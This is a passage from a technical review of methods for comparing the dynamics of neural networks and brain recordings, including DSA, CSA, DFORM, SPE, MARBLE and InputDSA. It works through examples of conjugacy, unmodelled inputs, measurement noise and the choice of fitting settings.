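4. Compute how far P_θ is from satisfying PF = GP, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of θ to find the smallest result:

d(F, G) = min over θ of ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

The nonlinear system used earlier illustrates the method:

x₁ → 0.9 x₁
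x₂ → 0.5 x₂ + 0.31 x₁²

It is conjugate to the linear system y₁ → 0.9 y₁, y₂ → 0.5 y₂. Let the candidates be h_θ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − θx₁²), and let the dictionaries be x₁, x₂, x₁² and y₁, y₂, y₁². The second observable y₂ translates into x₂ − θx₁², so P_θ has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −θ) and (0, 0, 1). The two products PF and GP differ in a single entry, and the score for each θ is

0.31 |1 − θ| / √(3 + θ²)

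This is about 0.18 at θ = 0, where h_θ changes nothing, and 0 at θ = 1, which gives the true conjugacy. The matrix P₁ is not orthogonal, and the DSA distance between F and G is about 0.24.

### Tests with known conjugacies

In their first tests, Godara and colleagues used ten logistic maps x → kx(1 − x), with k from 2 to 4. With each method, they computed a reference table of all pairwise distances. They then replaced one map in each pair with a conjugate copy, made with the change of coordinates h_θ(x) = x + θ sin(πx), and recomputed the table. A measure that ignores changes of coordinates should give the same table. As θ rose to 0.3, the correlation between the two tables fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA. CSA also recovered the value of θ.

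Another test left the maps unchanged but described one system with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials. The correlation with the reference table was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. CSA had an advantage because it received both dictionaries and could work out the translation between them. An analyst who knew both dictionaries could also avoid the problem by using the same one for both systems.

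The correlations show whether each method's distances are stable, not whether they are correct. Four of the ten maps have k strictly between 2 and 3 and are topologically conjugate to one another, so a perfect test of topological conjugacy would put them at distance 0. No candidate change of coordinates h_θ can conjugate any two of them. Every h_θ is smooth with a smooth inverse, so a conjugacy of this form would preserve the eigenvalue at the fixed point, but the four maps have different eigenvalues there, from −0.22 to −0.89. With this family, CSA is therefore stricter than topological conjugacy.

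The delay-embedding tests are closer to how researchers use DSA. Each system contracted towards 0.5, multiplying the distance from that point by 0.5 or 0.8 at every step. Using 100 delays and rank 20, Godara and colleagues compared each system with a conjugate version in wavy coordinates, varying the number and height of the waves. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08, while the DSA distance rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8.

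These numbers are on different scales. Godara and colleagues divided the DSA distances by √20 (the original values were about 2.2 to 3.6), while CSA divides by the size of P. CSA stayed nearly flat while DSA did not, which is more informative than the difference between their values. But the reported averages cover only conjugate pairs, so this test does not show that CSA gives a high distance for pairs that are not conjugate.

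DSA probably separated the twins because one recording contains decaying terms that the other lacks. The contraction with factor 0.8 produces a constant plus one term that is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. In wavy coordinates, the activity near the fixed point also contains terms that are multiplied by 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and so on. The second fitted operator needs extra eigenvalues to reproduce these terms, and no rotation can remove those eigenvalues. A distance based only on the eigenvalues of the fitted operators would have the same problem.

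### What a defender of DSA can answer

In every experiment, Godara and colleagues gave CSA a family of maps that contained the true one. The delay-embedding version also used the systems' equations to compute the delay observables at arbitrary states. Nobody has either kind of information for two brain recordings. Godara and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to isolate a mathematical problem, not offer a finished tool, and that CSA is not a metric.

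A defender can also question how often P fails to be orthogonal in practice. If the second recording is a relabelled copy of the first, h carries the first distribution of states to the second. P is then orthogonal if each set of observables is orthonormal under its own distribution. The original DSA scales the coordinates this way by whitening them. In the three-observable example, whitening both sets would reduce the DSA distance from 0.24 to 0. The delay version of DSA that Godara and colleagues tested leaves the coordinates with unequal variances, which may have increased its distances.

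Whitening helps only if the two sets of observables correspond, and the contraction and its twin show that they may not. Another problem is that two separately recorded systems may not visit corresponding states equally often.

Finally, many users care about decay rates or transient amplification, so they do not want a pure test of conjugacy. This is a good reason to use DSA, but anyone who gives it accepts the objection's main point, that DSA is not such a test.

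### DFORM: aligning the arrows directly

One could try to construct h by matching the Koopman eigenfunctions of two systems. *DFORM* (2024) points out that this is difficult because one eigenvalue can have several eigenfunctions. For example, under x → 0.9x, both x and |x| are eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 0.9. Matching x in one system with |x| in another would merge positive and negative states.

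DFORM, short for "diffeomorphic vector field alignment for learned models", aligns the vector fields of two systems without using operators. The later version by Chen and colleagues takes two continuous-time systems, dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = g(y). It learns a smooth map φ with a smooth inverse that makes the arrows of f point in the same directions as those of g.

Moving the arrows requires two operations. The map φ sends the state x to y = φ(x), and its Jacobian H(x) turns and stretches the arrow attached to x. The result is the pushforward vector field:

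(φ_*f)(y) = H(x) f(x), where x = φ⁻¹(y)

Under dx/dt = −x, the arrow at x = 1 is −1. The map φ(x) = 2x moves this arrow to y = 2 and doubles it to −2. The pushforward rule is therefore dy/dt = −y, which has the same form as the original.

The orbital similarity loss compares directions after scaling both arrows to length 1. For a system with n variables it is

J(y) = (1/n) ‖ φ_*f(y)/‖φ_*f(y)‖ − g(y)/‖g(y)‖ ‖² = (2/n)(1 − cos α)

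where α is the angle between the arrows. DFORM adds the corresponding loss for φ⁻¹, which carries g's arrows into the first state space. After training, the orbital similarity is the average cosine in whichever direction gives the lower value. A score of 1 means that all sampled arrows agree in direction.

The map φ has two parts. The first is an invertible matrix with an offset. The second is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a small neural network assigns a velocity to every point and each point moves along these velocities for one unit of time. This motion can be run backwards, so the second part is invertible whatever the network's weights are. Mirror images require the matrix, because the neural ODE cannot produce them.

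Training has two stages. The first adjusts only the matrix, which gives a rough alignment. The second adjusts both the matrix and the nonlinear part at a tenth of the learning rate. Penalties can keep the nonlinear part small and the matrix close to orthogonal. Training on two systems with 100 variables each took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Tests on equivalent and different systems

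Chen and colleagues first used only the matrix part to align random linear systems. When a linear change of coordinates linked the two systems, the average cosine stayed above 0.95 even with 128 variables. When the systems were equivalent only through a nonlinear map, most scores were still above 0.8.

They then compared 16-variable linear systems that varied in how many eigenvalues had positive real parts, meaning how many directions led away from the fixed point. Systems with the same number of these eigenvalues are topologically equivalent, and their mean similarity was generally above 0.8. The score fell gradually as the difference in this number grew, so it gives a degree of similarity rather than a yes-or-no answer.

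The full method helped when the true map was nonlinear. One test compared two versions of the Van der Pol oscillator, a system with a stable limit cycle that was nearly round in one version and distorted in the other. The matrix alone gave a cosine of 0.904, and adding the neural ODE raised it to 0.971. In a test with eight variables, the matrix again scored above 0.9 even though the true map was nonlinear. A high score from a linear map is therefore weak evidence that the true map is linear.

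The most useful test for memory networks used a line attractor and four altered versions of it, two with a single stable fixed point and two with two stable fixed points. Similarity was almost perfect within each pair and much lower between the pairs. The line attractor was fairly similar to both pairs, although under exact equivalence it would differ from all four versions.

But a loss based only on direction can also exaggerate small differences. Near a slightly leaky line attractor, the drift along the line may be a thousand times slower than the return to it. Scaling every arrow to length 1 gives the drift as much weight as any fast movement. For systems of this kind, Chen and colleagues recommend their version of the loss that also matches speed.

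### Many maps can be equally good

DFORM often aligned two linear systems almost perfectly with a matrix quite different from the one used to create the second system. Both matrices can be correct, because some maps leave a system's dynamics unchanged. The example φ(x) = 2x does this for dx/dt = −x, and every system has other such maps. For instance, moving each state forward along its own trajectory for one second changes the states but not the rule. Applying such a map before any correct φ gives the same pushforward arrows, so the combined map is also correct.

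For nonlinear systems, this freedom can lead the search to a wrong map. Chen and colleagues applied linear transformations to RNNs that had a fixed point at zero and often others elsewhere. Some training runs matched the Jacobians at zero very well but mapped the other fixed points to the wrong places. Near zero each network is almost linear, so many maps fit equally well there, but most of them fail farther away. Choosing the best of five runs usually solved the problem.

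Chen and colleagues conclude that methods based on linear approximations, including DSA, are fundamentally limited. Their argument applies more to the recovered map than to the distance. Rotations that align two fitted operators equally well give the same DSA distance, and DSA does not use the rotation to locate fixed points. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that restricting the search to rotations and reflections removes most of the ambiguity.

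### Finding saddles and cycles with templates

A smooth invertible map requires both systems to have the same number of variables. To compare a large network with a simple two-variable template, DFORM changes the network's coordinates and compares only the first two with the template. One can then locate a fixed point or cycle in the template and use the inverse map φ⁻¹ to find its counterpart in the network.

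This could reveal structures that simulations miss, such as saddle limit cycles, the looped counterparts of saddle points. Almost every simulated trajectory moves away from such a cycle, whether time runs forwards or backwards. Chen and colleagues hid one in a system with 18 variables by combining a two-variable oscillator with 16 linear variables and rotating the state space. The simulated trajectories showed no obvious structure, but DFORM recovered the cycle almost perfectly. In another system with 18 variables, it placed both stable and saddle fixed points very close to their true positions.

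These searches were easier than a search of an unfamiliar network would be. The template was exactly the system that Chen and colleagues had hidden, and a rotation was enough to uncover it. They also drew the training states from a band around the hidden cycle, with random values for the other 16 variables, but in an unfamiliar network they would not know where to sample.

Their last test used 30 models fitted to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of people at rest. Each model described one person's brain with 100 units, one per region. Earlier simulations had found stable limit cycles in 11 models and only stable fixed points in the other 19. Chen and colleagues aligned all 30 with a limit-cycle template. The models with cycles generally scored above about 0.8 and the others below, although a few without cycles also scored high.

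The result confirms known properties of the fitted models but does not show that the people's brains contain limit cycles. When half of the sampled states came from a broad distribution around zero instead of the region where each model settles, the match to the cycles worsened and the two groups became harder to separate.

### Methods that start from data

DFORM normally uses the equations of both systems, which researchers have for a trained RNN but not for a brain. But in principle it needs only a sample of states and their velocities. *Characterizing Nonlinear Dynamics via Smooth Prototype Equivalences* (Friedman, Moriel et al., 2025) pursues this idea with smooth prototype equivalence (SPE), which builds on the 2024 version of DFORM.

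SPE compares the data with a small set of templates. The main ones follow

dr/dt = r(a − r²), dθ/dt = ω

where r is the distance from the center and θ the angle. If a is positive, states approach a limit cycle of radius √a, and if a is negative, they approach the center. The sign of ω sets the direction of rotation. For each template, an invertible neural network learns to align the data's arrows with the template's, again ignoring speed. The template with the lowest loss gives the classification, and the inverse map draws its cycle or fixed point in the original state space.

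The data do not have to form a time series. Friedman and colleagues analyzed gene activity in single human cells. Measuring a cell destroys it, so it can't be recorded twice. Other software estimated from each snapshot how fast gene activity was changing. SPE found a loop along which genes from different phases of cell division rose and fell alternately, as expected. On simulated systems with two variables, SPE still averaged about 70 percent accuracy with only 50 noisy velocity vectors.

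Dynamical archetype analysis (DAA), which Sagodi and Park introduced in 2025, also learns a smooth change of coordinates. According to Chen and colleagues, it minimizes the mismatch between trajectories aligned in time and therefore matches speed as well as direction. This helps when timing matters, but small differences in speed can add up. If two oscillators have periods of 100 and 101 steps, they are half a cycle apart after about 50 cycles, even if the shapes of their cycles match perfectly.

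MARBLE, which Gosztolai and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares two systems without searching for the map φ between them. As Chen and colleagues describe it, MARBLE samples small patches of each vector field, uses a neural network to summarize each patch as a short list of numbers, and compares the two collections by optimal transport. However, local patches may not show a system's overall structure. For example, a long line attractor and a ring can look the same everywhere except at the ends of the line.

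| Method | Requirements | What it matches | Comparison | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | fitted operators and a family of maps; with delays, also the equations | speed and direction | pairs | the family excludes the true map |
| DFORM | equations, or states with velocities | direction, optionally speed | pairs or templates | the search stops at a poor map |
| DAA | trajectories | speed and direction | a system with an archetype | small timing errors accumulate |
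| SPE | states with velocities | direction | templates | a flexible map fits the wrong template |
| MARBLE | states with velocities | local patterns of arrows | pairs, without a map | local patterns hide a global difference |

### Maps that are too narrow or too flexible

A map that is too restricted makes equivalent systems look different. In SPE, a purely linear map turns the template's circle into an ellipse, so it cannot match a limit cycle of another shape. Extra flexibility can also lower accuracy. With 250 arrows per system, Friedman and colleagues reached 89 percent accuracy using a network with two layers and four frequencies, but only 77 percent with five layers and seven frequencies. For complicated cycles, they found that it worked better to train a linear map first and then free the remaining parameters, much like the two stages in DFORM.

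The search may also get stuck in practice if the template starts out rotating in the wrong direction. Experiments by He on a related method used networks that can bend the plane but never reflect it, so they cannot turn a clockwise cycle into a counterclockwise one. Training can then correct the direction only by slowing the template's rotation to zero and restarting it the other way. SPE avoids this problem by including separate templates for the two directions.

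A flexible map can even hide a difference in decay rates. The map between x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x does this by squeezing the region around the fixed point. In experiments by He, the network similarly confined a mismatch in eigenvalues to a neighborhood so small that no training samples fell in it, and the loss was therefore low even though no smooth conjugacy existed. Sampling distances from the fixed point evenly on a logarithmic scale helped expose the mismatch, because very small distances then received as much weight as large ones.

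For data without known equations, Friedman and colleagues suggest a simpler check. They refitted the map to random halves of the data and compared where it placed the limit cycle. The position hardly changed when the template rotated in the right direction. With a wrong template, the network could still deform the template to fit each half, but the cycle's position varied noticeably between fits.

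## Separating the effect of inputs from internal dynamics

DSA, the spectral distances and the searches for a conjugacy all treat each system as autonomous. Two copies of one network can then look different only because they receive different inputs. Take a network with a single unit,

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t)

and an analyst who records x, ignores u and fits x(t+1) = a x(t). If u is white noise, with each value independent of the last, a long recording gives a = 0.5. If u drifts slowly, so that each value is 0.9 times the last plus fresh noise, the fit gives

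a = (0.5 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.97

The state x(t) already includes u(t−1), which is similar to u(t), so the regression attributes the input's persistence to the unit. The fitted unit takes about 20 steps to halve its state, while the real unit takes one step. The DSA distance between the two copies is 0.47, which is more than the 0.4 between units with multipliers of 0.9 and 0.5.

Adding delays does not solve the problem. A fit with two past values has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 for the slow input, and 0.5 and 0 for white noise. With the slow input, the fit finds the unit's correct value of 0.5 but also includes the input's 0.9. A unit with multiplier 0.9 and an input with correlation 0.5 would produce a recording with the same statistics, so no method that uses only x can tell the two cases apart. The paper on *BRAID*, a method for modeling neural activity together with behavior, warns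 that researchers often leave out even easily measured inputs, such as sensory stimuli.

### Equivalence for every input value

Two input-driven systems with rules f(x, u) and g(y, u) are equivalent if a single relabelling h satisfies

h(f(x, u)) = g(h(x), u) for every state x and every input u

Each fixed input value gives an autonomous system with its own flow, as *Dynamic mode decomposition for interconnected control systems* (2017) describes. The definition requires the same h to work for all of these systems.

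The same h must work for every input value. Consider x → 0.5x + u and y → 0.5y + u². For each constant input, both systems decay to a fixed point at the same rate, so a shift of the states makes them conjugate. But the second system responds identically to inputs of +1 and −1, so a common h would have to satisfy h(0.5x + 1) = h(0.5x − 1) and would therefore map different states to the same state.

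The definition also distinguishes the one-unit memory tanh(2x + u) from the copy with a tenth of the input strength, because when the input is held at 3, the original has one fixed point and the copy has three.

*On local linearization of control systems* describes a looser notion of equivalence, which also allows replacing the input with a function of the state and a new input. In discrete time, setting u = 0.4x + v would make 0.5x + u equivalent to 0.9x + v. This suits an engineer who can add feedback, but it removes the difference in internal dynamics that a comparison of networks is meant to detect.

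### DMD with control

If the input is known, the simplest remedy is to include it in the regression. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, fit

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

by stacking the states and inputs in one matrix and finding the A and B that best predict the next states. In the one-unit example this returns A = 0.5 and B = 1 for both inputs.

The method is less reliable when some units are unrecorded, because inputs also reach the recorded units through them. Suppose the analyst records unit p but not unit q:

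p(t+1) = 0.5 p(t) + q(t) + u(t)
q(t+1) = 0.8 q(t) + u(t)

Eliminating q gives an exact rule for the recorded unit:

p(t+1) = 1.3 p(t) − 0.4 p(t−1) + u(t) + 0.2 u(t−1)

The input enters both units with weight 1, but a regression with delays returns the weights 1 and 0.2. If q decayed with a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the weights would be 1 and 0.5. The estimate of B thus depends on the dynamics of the hidden unit, and the two systems appear to receive their input differently even though they receive it in the same way. Huang and colleagues derive this bias for linear systems in general.

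### Subspace identification

To remove the bias, Huang and colleagues use subspace identification, an established technique from control engineering. It assumes that the recorded activity y is a linear readout of a larger, unobserved state x:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C x(t)

The state contains everything in the past that matters for the future, apart from later inputs. The method uses this to estimate the state before it estimates the rule:

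1. For each moment in the recording, stack the preceding inputs and activity into a "past" vector, and the following activity into a "future" vector. Stack the following inputs separately.
2. Subtract from the past and future vectors whatever a linear regression can predict from the following inputs.
3. Predict what remains of the future from what remains of the past. Measurement noise that is independent from step to step is unpredictable, so it largely drops out.
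4. Compute the singular value decomposition of the predictions and keep the first r dimensions. This gives an estimated state for each moment.
5. Regress each estimated state on the previous state and input, which gives A and B.

In the example, the predictions have two dimensions, one for each unit, although the analyst recorded only one unit. Huang and colleagues call the method subspace DMD with control. The analyst can also apply nonlinear functions to the recorded activity first.

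The data determine the state only up to an invertible change of coordinates, and the decomposition in step 4 fixes the coordinates. In the standard version, multiplying all recorded activity by 4 doubles the estimated states, and so doubles B. Analysts should therefore put recordings on a common scale before comparing input matrices.

### InputDSA

InputDSA compares the fitted systems (A₁, B₁) and (A₂, B₂) through their controllability matrices:

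K = [B, AB, A²B, …]

Each successive block of K shows what remains of a brief input pulse after one more step. A linear system is controllable, meaning that inputs can drive its state to any chosen point, if the columns of K span the state space. The eigenvalues of KKᵀ show how easily inputs move the state in each direction. Larger eigenvalues mean easier control, although Huang and colleagues state the reverse at one point.

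If a rotation or reflection C turns the first system into the second, then A₂ = CA₁C⁻¹ and B₂ = CB₁. In the next block,

A₂B₂ = CA₁C⁻¹CB₁ = CA₁B₁

and C⁻¹ cancels in every later block too. C therefore acts on K from one side only, and the combined score is

min over C of ‖CK₁ − K₂‖²

This is an ordinary Procrustes problem. One singular value decomposition, K₂K₁ᵀ = USVᵀ, gives the best alignment C = UVᵀ without an iterative search. Huang and colleagues report about a millisecond per alignment, compared with about a second for DSA. Fitting the operators is now the slowest step, taking about a minute for a recording with 50 dimensions and 10,000 time steps.

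With C fixed, two further scores show where the difference lies:

state score = ‖CA₁Cᵀ − A₂‖²
input score = ‖CB₁ − B₂‖²

The one-unit systems 0.5x + u and 0.9x + u have a state score of 0.16 and an input score of 0, while 0.5x + u and 0.5x + 2u have a state score of 0 and an input score of 1. Analysts can also choose the best C for each score separately, but computing the state score then requires the slow search again. With a single input channel, a separately optimized input score compares only the lengths of B₁ and B₂, because a rotation can point a vector in any direction.

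Huang and colleagues claim to prove that the combined score is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one system into the other. The proof works only if the input reaches every part of the state, but they do not require this. Let A₁ = diag(0.9, 0.5) and A₂ = diag(0.9, 0.1), and let the input enter only the first unit of each system. The second unit never appears in K, so the combined score is 0. The state score is 0.16, so the state score is worth computing even when the combined score is small.

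A related problem is that the alignment favors directions that the input drives strongly. In tests with a known C, the state score became biased at about 30 dimensions. Adding the blocks AᵀB, (Aᵀ)²B and so on to K kept the errors small up to at least 150 dimensions.

### Simulations with known answers

Huang and colleagues combined two internal matrices A with two input matrices B to make four types of system. Each system had 20 dimensions and followed a nearly linear rule with small tanh terms. They ran each type four times for 5,000 steps, with a new random input and starting state each time, and used two of the 20 dimensions to compute the distances between all 16 recordings.

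They measured success by the silhouette score. For each recording, let a be the average distance to recordings with the same matrix (A or B, depending on the test), and b the average distance to those with the other. The score is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b). It is 1 for perfect, tight clusters and 0 if the groups are no closer within than between. In a representative run, the scores were:

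| Fitting method | State | Input |
|---|---|---|
| DMD, as in DSA | 0.60 | not available |
| DMD with control | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMD with control | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The subspace version was also consistently the best over 100 repetitions with new random matrices. As the systems grew to 1,000 dimensions, still with only two observed, its state scores declined gradually but its input scores remained good. DMD with control never gave reliable input scores.

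The results are strong evidence that the subspace step corrects the bias in B, but the evidence on internal dynamics is weaker. A silhouette score of about 0.7 can correspond to perfectly separated groups, so ordinary DSA may have done better than its score of 0.60 suggests. Huang and colleagues also drew all inputs from the same kind of smoothed noise, so they did not test the most troublesome case, in which identical systems receive inputs with different correlations.

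### Noisy and substitute inputs

Researchers rarely know the exact input to a brain area, so they use substitutes such as the stimulus or the animal's movements. Huang and colleagues repeated their simulation with ten kinds of input distortion, including added noise, smoothing and missing values. They correlated the resulting distances with those from the true input. The correlations mostly stayed above 0.75 even when the error had nearly as much variance as the input. Random polynomial distortions gave a similar pattern. The state scores were the most robust and the input scores were the least.

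The fitted matrices may still have been inaccurate. In the one-unit example with the slow input, measurement error in the input with a tenth of the input's variance changes the fitted A from 0.5 to 0.64 and B from 1 to 0.70. Error with the same variance as the input changes them to 0.88 and 0.19. The regression underestimates the effect of the noisy input and compensates by overestimating the unit's own persistence. Huang and colleagues found the same tendency in their simulations. Distances can still be reliable if the errors are similar across systems, but identical systems may look different if the input to one is measured more precisely than the input to another.

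Huang and colleagues also trained 64-unit RNNs to move a simulated point mass with four muscles to random targets. They compared the networks at 20 stages of training, first using the true input (what the network senses) and then using substitutes such as muscle commands, position, velocity or target. For the input scores, substitutes that correlated better with the true input generally worked better, and muscle commands combined with position worked well.

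The state scores correlated strongly with the correct ones for every substitute, even random numbers. Random numbers carry no information about the input, so including them is much like ignoring the input. The input therefore probably had little effect on the state comparison in these networks. If so, the test is little evidence of whether substitutes help when the input does have an effect. Huang and colleagues instead take the result as a sign of robustness, and suggest that even a weakly correlated substitute can improve the comparison of internal dynamics.

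### When the regression cannot find B

InputDSA assumes that inputs add to the state, but some inputs change how the next state depends on the current one. Suppose a noisy unit follows x(t+1) = (0.5 + 0.4 u(t)) x(t) + noise, where u is randomly +1 or −1. The input switches the multiplier between 0.9 and 0.1, yet the additive fit returns A = 0.5 and B = 0, as if the input had no effect. *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition of Control-affine Systems* (Abudia, Rosenfeld and Kamalapurkar, 2025) estimates models in which the effect of an input can depend on the state. These models are meant to predict a system's response to new inputs, and comparing two systems would still require a suitable distance.

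Inputs that depend on the state cause a different problem. Proctor and colleagues give the example of a unit that grows by a factor of 1.5 per step but is stabilized by the input u = −x. Ordinary DMD returns 0.5. They recover 1.5, but only by supplying the correct B. If B is unknown, every pair with A − B = 0.5 fits perfectly, and the standard solution is the smallest such pair, A = 0.25 and B = −0.25. Feedback is common. For example, the movements of an agent tracking an odour determine what it smells next, and a language model reads the tokens it has just written. Subspace identification can handle feedback as long as the input is not a linear function of the state, and special methods exist for some of the harder cases.

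An input can also vary too little to determine A and B. If u is always 1, the unit 0.5x + u settles at x = 2, and any A and B with 2A + B = 2 then fit the data. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to rule out such alternatives.

Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, had trouble applying InputDSA to networks with random, fixed recurrent weights. The method failed when the input was a standard chaotic test signal, which they attribute to the signal's low dimensionality. Huang and colleagues succeeded with a single channel of smoothed noise, so the number of channels cannot be the whole explanation. In a simulated swimming task, subspace identification became unstable and produced distances above a million. Mai and Clarke attribute this to recurrent weights close to the edge of chaos, but feedback may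 also have contributed, because the inputs included the agent's previous action. They switched to DMD with control, which was reasonable because they could observe every unit.

### Constant inputs, perturbations and residuals

Holding the input constant avoids the need to estimate B. The state of 0.5x + u then moves half the remaining distance to its fixed point at each step, whatever the constant is. An analyst can easily hold the input to a trained RNN constant and repeat this for several input values. However, the recording is informative only until the state settles, and no experimenter can hold constant all the signals that a brain area receives from other areas.

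Researchers can also exchange parts between artificial networks. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compares networks trained on symbolic inputs with networks trained on realistic sensory inputs. When recurrent weights from the first group received realistic inputs through a retrained input layer, they produced dynamics indistinguishable from those of the second group. The signals from the retrained layer still differed greatly from those in the second group, so they do not explain the match. The reverse exchange only partly reproduced the original dynamics.

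Perturbations reveal the internal dynamics even when the ordinary input is unknown. If an experimenter adds 1 to the state of the example unit, the difference from an unperturbed run with the same input is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, because the input cancels out. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation* that linking activity to behavior cannot by itself reveal the mechanism that shapes the activity. They perturbed the motor cortex of primates during reaching, using light-activated neurons (optogenetics) and electrical stimulation, according to O'Shea's summary of the study. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) points out that optogenetics also lets experimenters control how similar two inputs are.

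Perturbation experiments could settle questions that ordinary recordings leave open. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* fits models to recordings from a task in which context determines which evidence matters. Models in which context changes the inputs, the internal dynamics or both could all explain the data, but they would respond differently to perturbations. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports a similar ambiguity. Huang and colleagues suggest applying the same perturbations to a model and a brain circuit and comparing the responses with InputDSA. In a brain, though, a perturbation can spread to other areas and return as new input, so the response may reflect a larger circuit than the one recorded. Proctor and colleagues note that estimating B from the first response to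 a pulse is more sensitive to noise than estimating it from a long and varied input history.

Fitting a rule to trial-to-trial residuals requires no intervention. The analyst subtracts the average trajectory from each trial, which cancels any input shared by all trials, and fits the rule to the remaining deviations, as in the decision models with matched averages. But signals from other brain areas also vary between trials. In the one-unit example, the fit gives the correct multiplier of 0.5 if this variation is white noise, but 0.97 again if it has a step-to-step correlation of 0.9, however many trials the analyst averages. Residuals also contain no information about how the shared input enters the system, because the subtraction removes its effect.

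## Estimation error, noise and the choice of settings

Unmodeled inputs, measurement noise, different sampling rates or short recordings can make two copies of one network look different, because the fitted operators depend on the data as well as on the systems.

### Measurement noise and sampling rate

Suppose a single unit follows x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise, and the noise keeps the variance of x at 1. Least squares estimates the coefficient by dividing the covariance between successive values by the variance, so a long, clean recording gives 0.9. Now suppose the recording device adds an independent error with variance 0.25 to each value. Errors at different steps are unrelated, so the covariance is still 0.9, but the variance rises to 1.25 and the estimate falls to 0.9/1.25 = 0.72.

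A clean model and a noisy recording of the same system are therefore 0.18 apart, however long the recording is. If two recordings of the same system contain the same amount of noise, their fits agree, but the noise also shrinks real differences between systems. For example, multipliers of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.72 and 0.4 if both signals have variance 1, so the distance falls from 0.4 to 0.32.

The same error reduces the estimated coefficient more when the signal is weaker. If a second unit also has multiplier 0.9 but a signal variance of only 0.25, its coefficient falls to 0.45. The noisy operator for the two units is then 13 degrees from the clean one under the angular form of DSA, even though that form ignores overall scaling.

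Adding a delay only partly helps. With two past values, the noisy recording of the first unit gives the eigenvalues 0.84 and −0.32, while the clean one gives 0.9 and 0. The larger eigenvalue is nearly right, but the extra delay raises the spectral distance between the recordings from 0.18 to 0.32. A better remedy is to divide the covariance of values two steps apart, 0.81, by that of values one step apart, 0.9. The result is 0.9, because the measurement error affects neither covariance. Subspace identification uses the same principle.

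Noise that enters the state itself is less harmful, because the system's rule acts on it as it does on any other activity. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues simulated one-variable systems with the same multiplier but five different levels of this noise, and DSA did not distinguish them. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, increasing this noise hardly affected how well InputDSA grouped systems by their internal dynamics, but it gradually worsened the grouping by input.

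The fitted value also depends on the sampling rate. Recording only every second step of the clean unit changes it from 0.9 to 0.81. Converting both values to continuous time removes this difference only when the recordings are free of noise. For the noisy unit, full sampling gives 0.72, while sampling every second step gives 0.81/1.25 = 0.65, which corresponds to 0.80 per original step. Conversion can also fail for fast oscillations. A rotation of 108 degrees per step becomes 216 degrees when sampled every second step, which looks the same as 144 degrees in the opposite direction.

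Smoothing makes neural activity look more persistent. Huang and colleagues counted spikes in rat recordings in 50-millisecond bins and smoothed the counts with a one-sided Gaussian filter 250 milliseconds wide. Such a filter produces a correlation of about 0.89 between successive bins even in pure noise. Two recordings should therefore have the same smoothing before their decay rates are compared.

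### Short recordings, unvisited states and dimension reduction

Random estimation error shrinks as a recording gets longer, but it grows with the rank. Suppose 100 unconnected units all follow the noisy rule with multiplier 0.9. After 10,000 steps, each entry of the fitted matrix has a standard error of about 0.004. But the matrix has 10,000 entries, so the fits from two such recordings are about 0.6 apart before alignment, and a rotation can remove only part of this. With ten units, the distance is about 0.06. A distance of 0.3 could therefore come entirely from estimation error at rank 100, but be a clear difference at rank 10.

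A longer recording doesn't help if it covers the wrong states. For example, the one-unit memory x → tanh(2x), with a little noise, has resting states at about ±0.96. If every trial stays near the upper state and the analyst subtracts the mean, the fit gives about 0.17, the rate at which small deviations shrink. If half the trials stay near each state, the fit gives almost 1, because the unit stays near the state where it starts. The two fits differ by about 0.83, even though both recordings come from the same unit.

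Many analysts also reduce the activity to a few principal components, the directions with the most variance, before fitting. Ostrow and colleagues argue that this preserves the dynamics within the retained directions because the reduction is linear, but that is true only if the discarded activity does not influence the retained activity. The loss was probably small in their flip-flop networks, because three components held 96 percent of the variance on average. In motor cortex, however, the reduction might remove weak preparatory activity that can determine a later movement.

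Nejatbakhsh and colleagues checked this step in their study of image generation by varying the number of components they kept between 2 and 20. The relative distances hardly changed beyond six components. They report the check for Procrustes distance, its noise-aware version and the causal distance, but not for DSA.

### Settings in published studies

Published studies use very different settings. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) applied DSA to RNNs that learn a task by combining simpler tasks, and to Mamba, a recent kind of state-space model. The table lists their settings alongside those of other studies.

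| Study | Data | Reduction before fitting | Delays | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrow and colleagues | flip-flop RNNs | 10 components | 75 | 100 |
| | three decision models | none reported | 100 | 50 |
| | bent ring | none reported | 10 | 1,000 |
| | ring cut into a line | none reported | 10 | 100 |
| | training statistics of image networks | none reported | 4 | 45 |
| | training of three-layer linear networks | none reported | 100 | 500 |
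| Nejatbakhsh and colleagues | one-variable systems | none | 3 | 30 |
| | image generation | 10 components | 9 | 10 |
| Guilhot and colleagues | RNNs and Mamba | 20 components | 33, six steps apart | not reported |
| Huang and colleagues | simulations, 2 of 20 variables observed | none | 150 | 20 |
| | RNNs tracking an odour | none reported | 40 | 50 |
| | rat recordings | components with 99 percent of variance, then a nonlinear reduction to 3 dimensions | 5 | 6 |

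Some of these ranks were too high to have any effect. Three delays of one variable give only three dimensions, but the rank was 30. The smallest bent ring had 100 neurons, so 10 delays gave 1,000 dimensions, and a rank of 1,000 discarded none of them.

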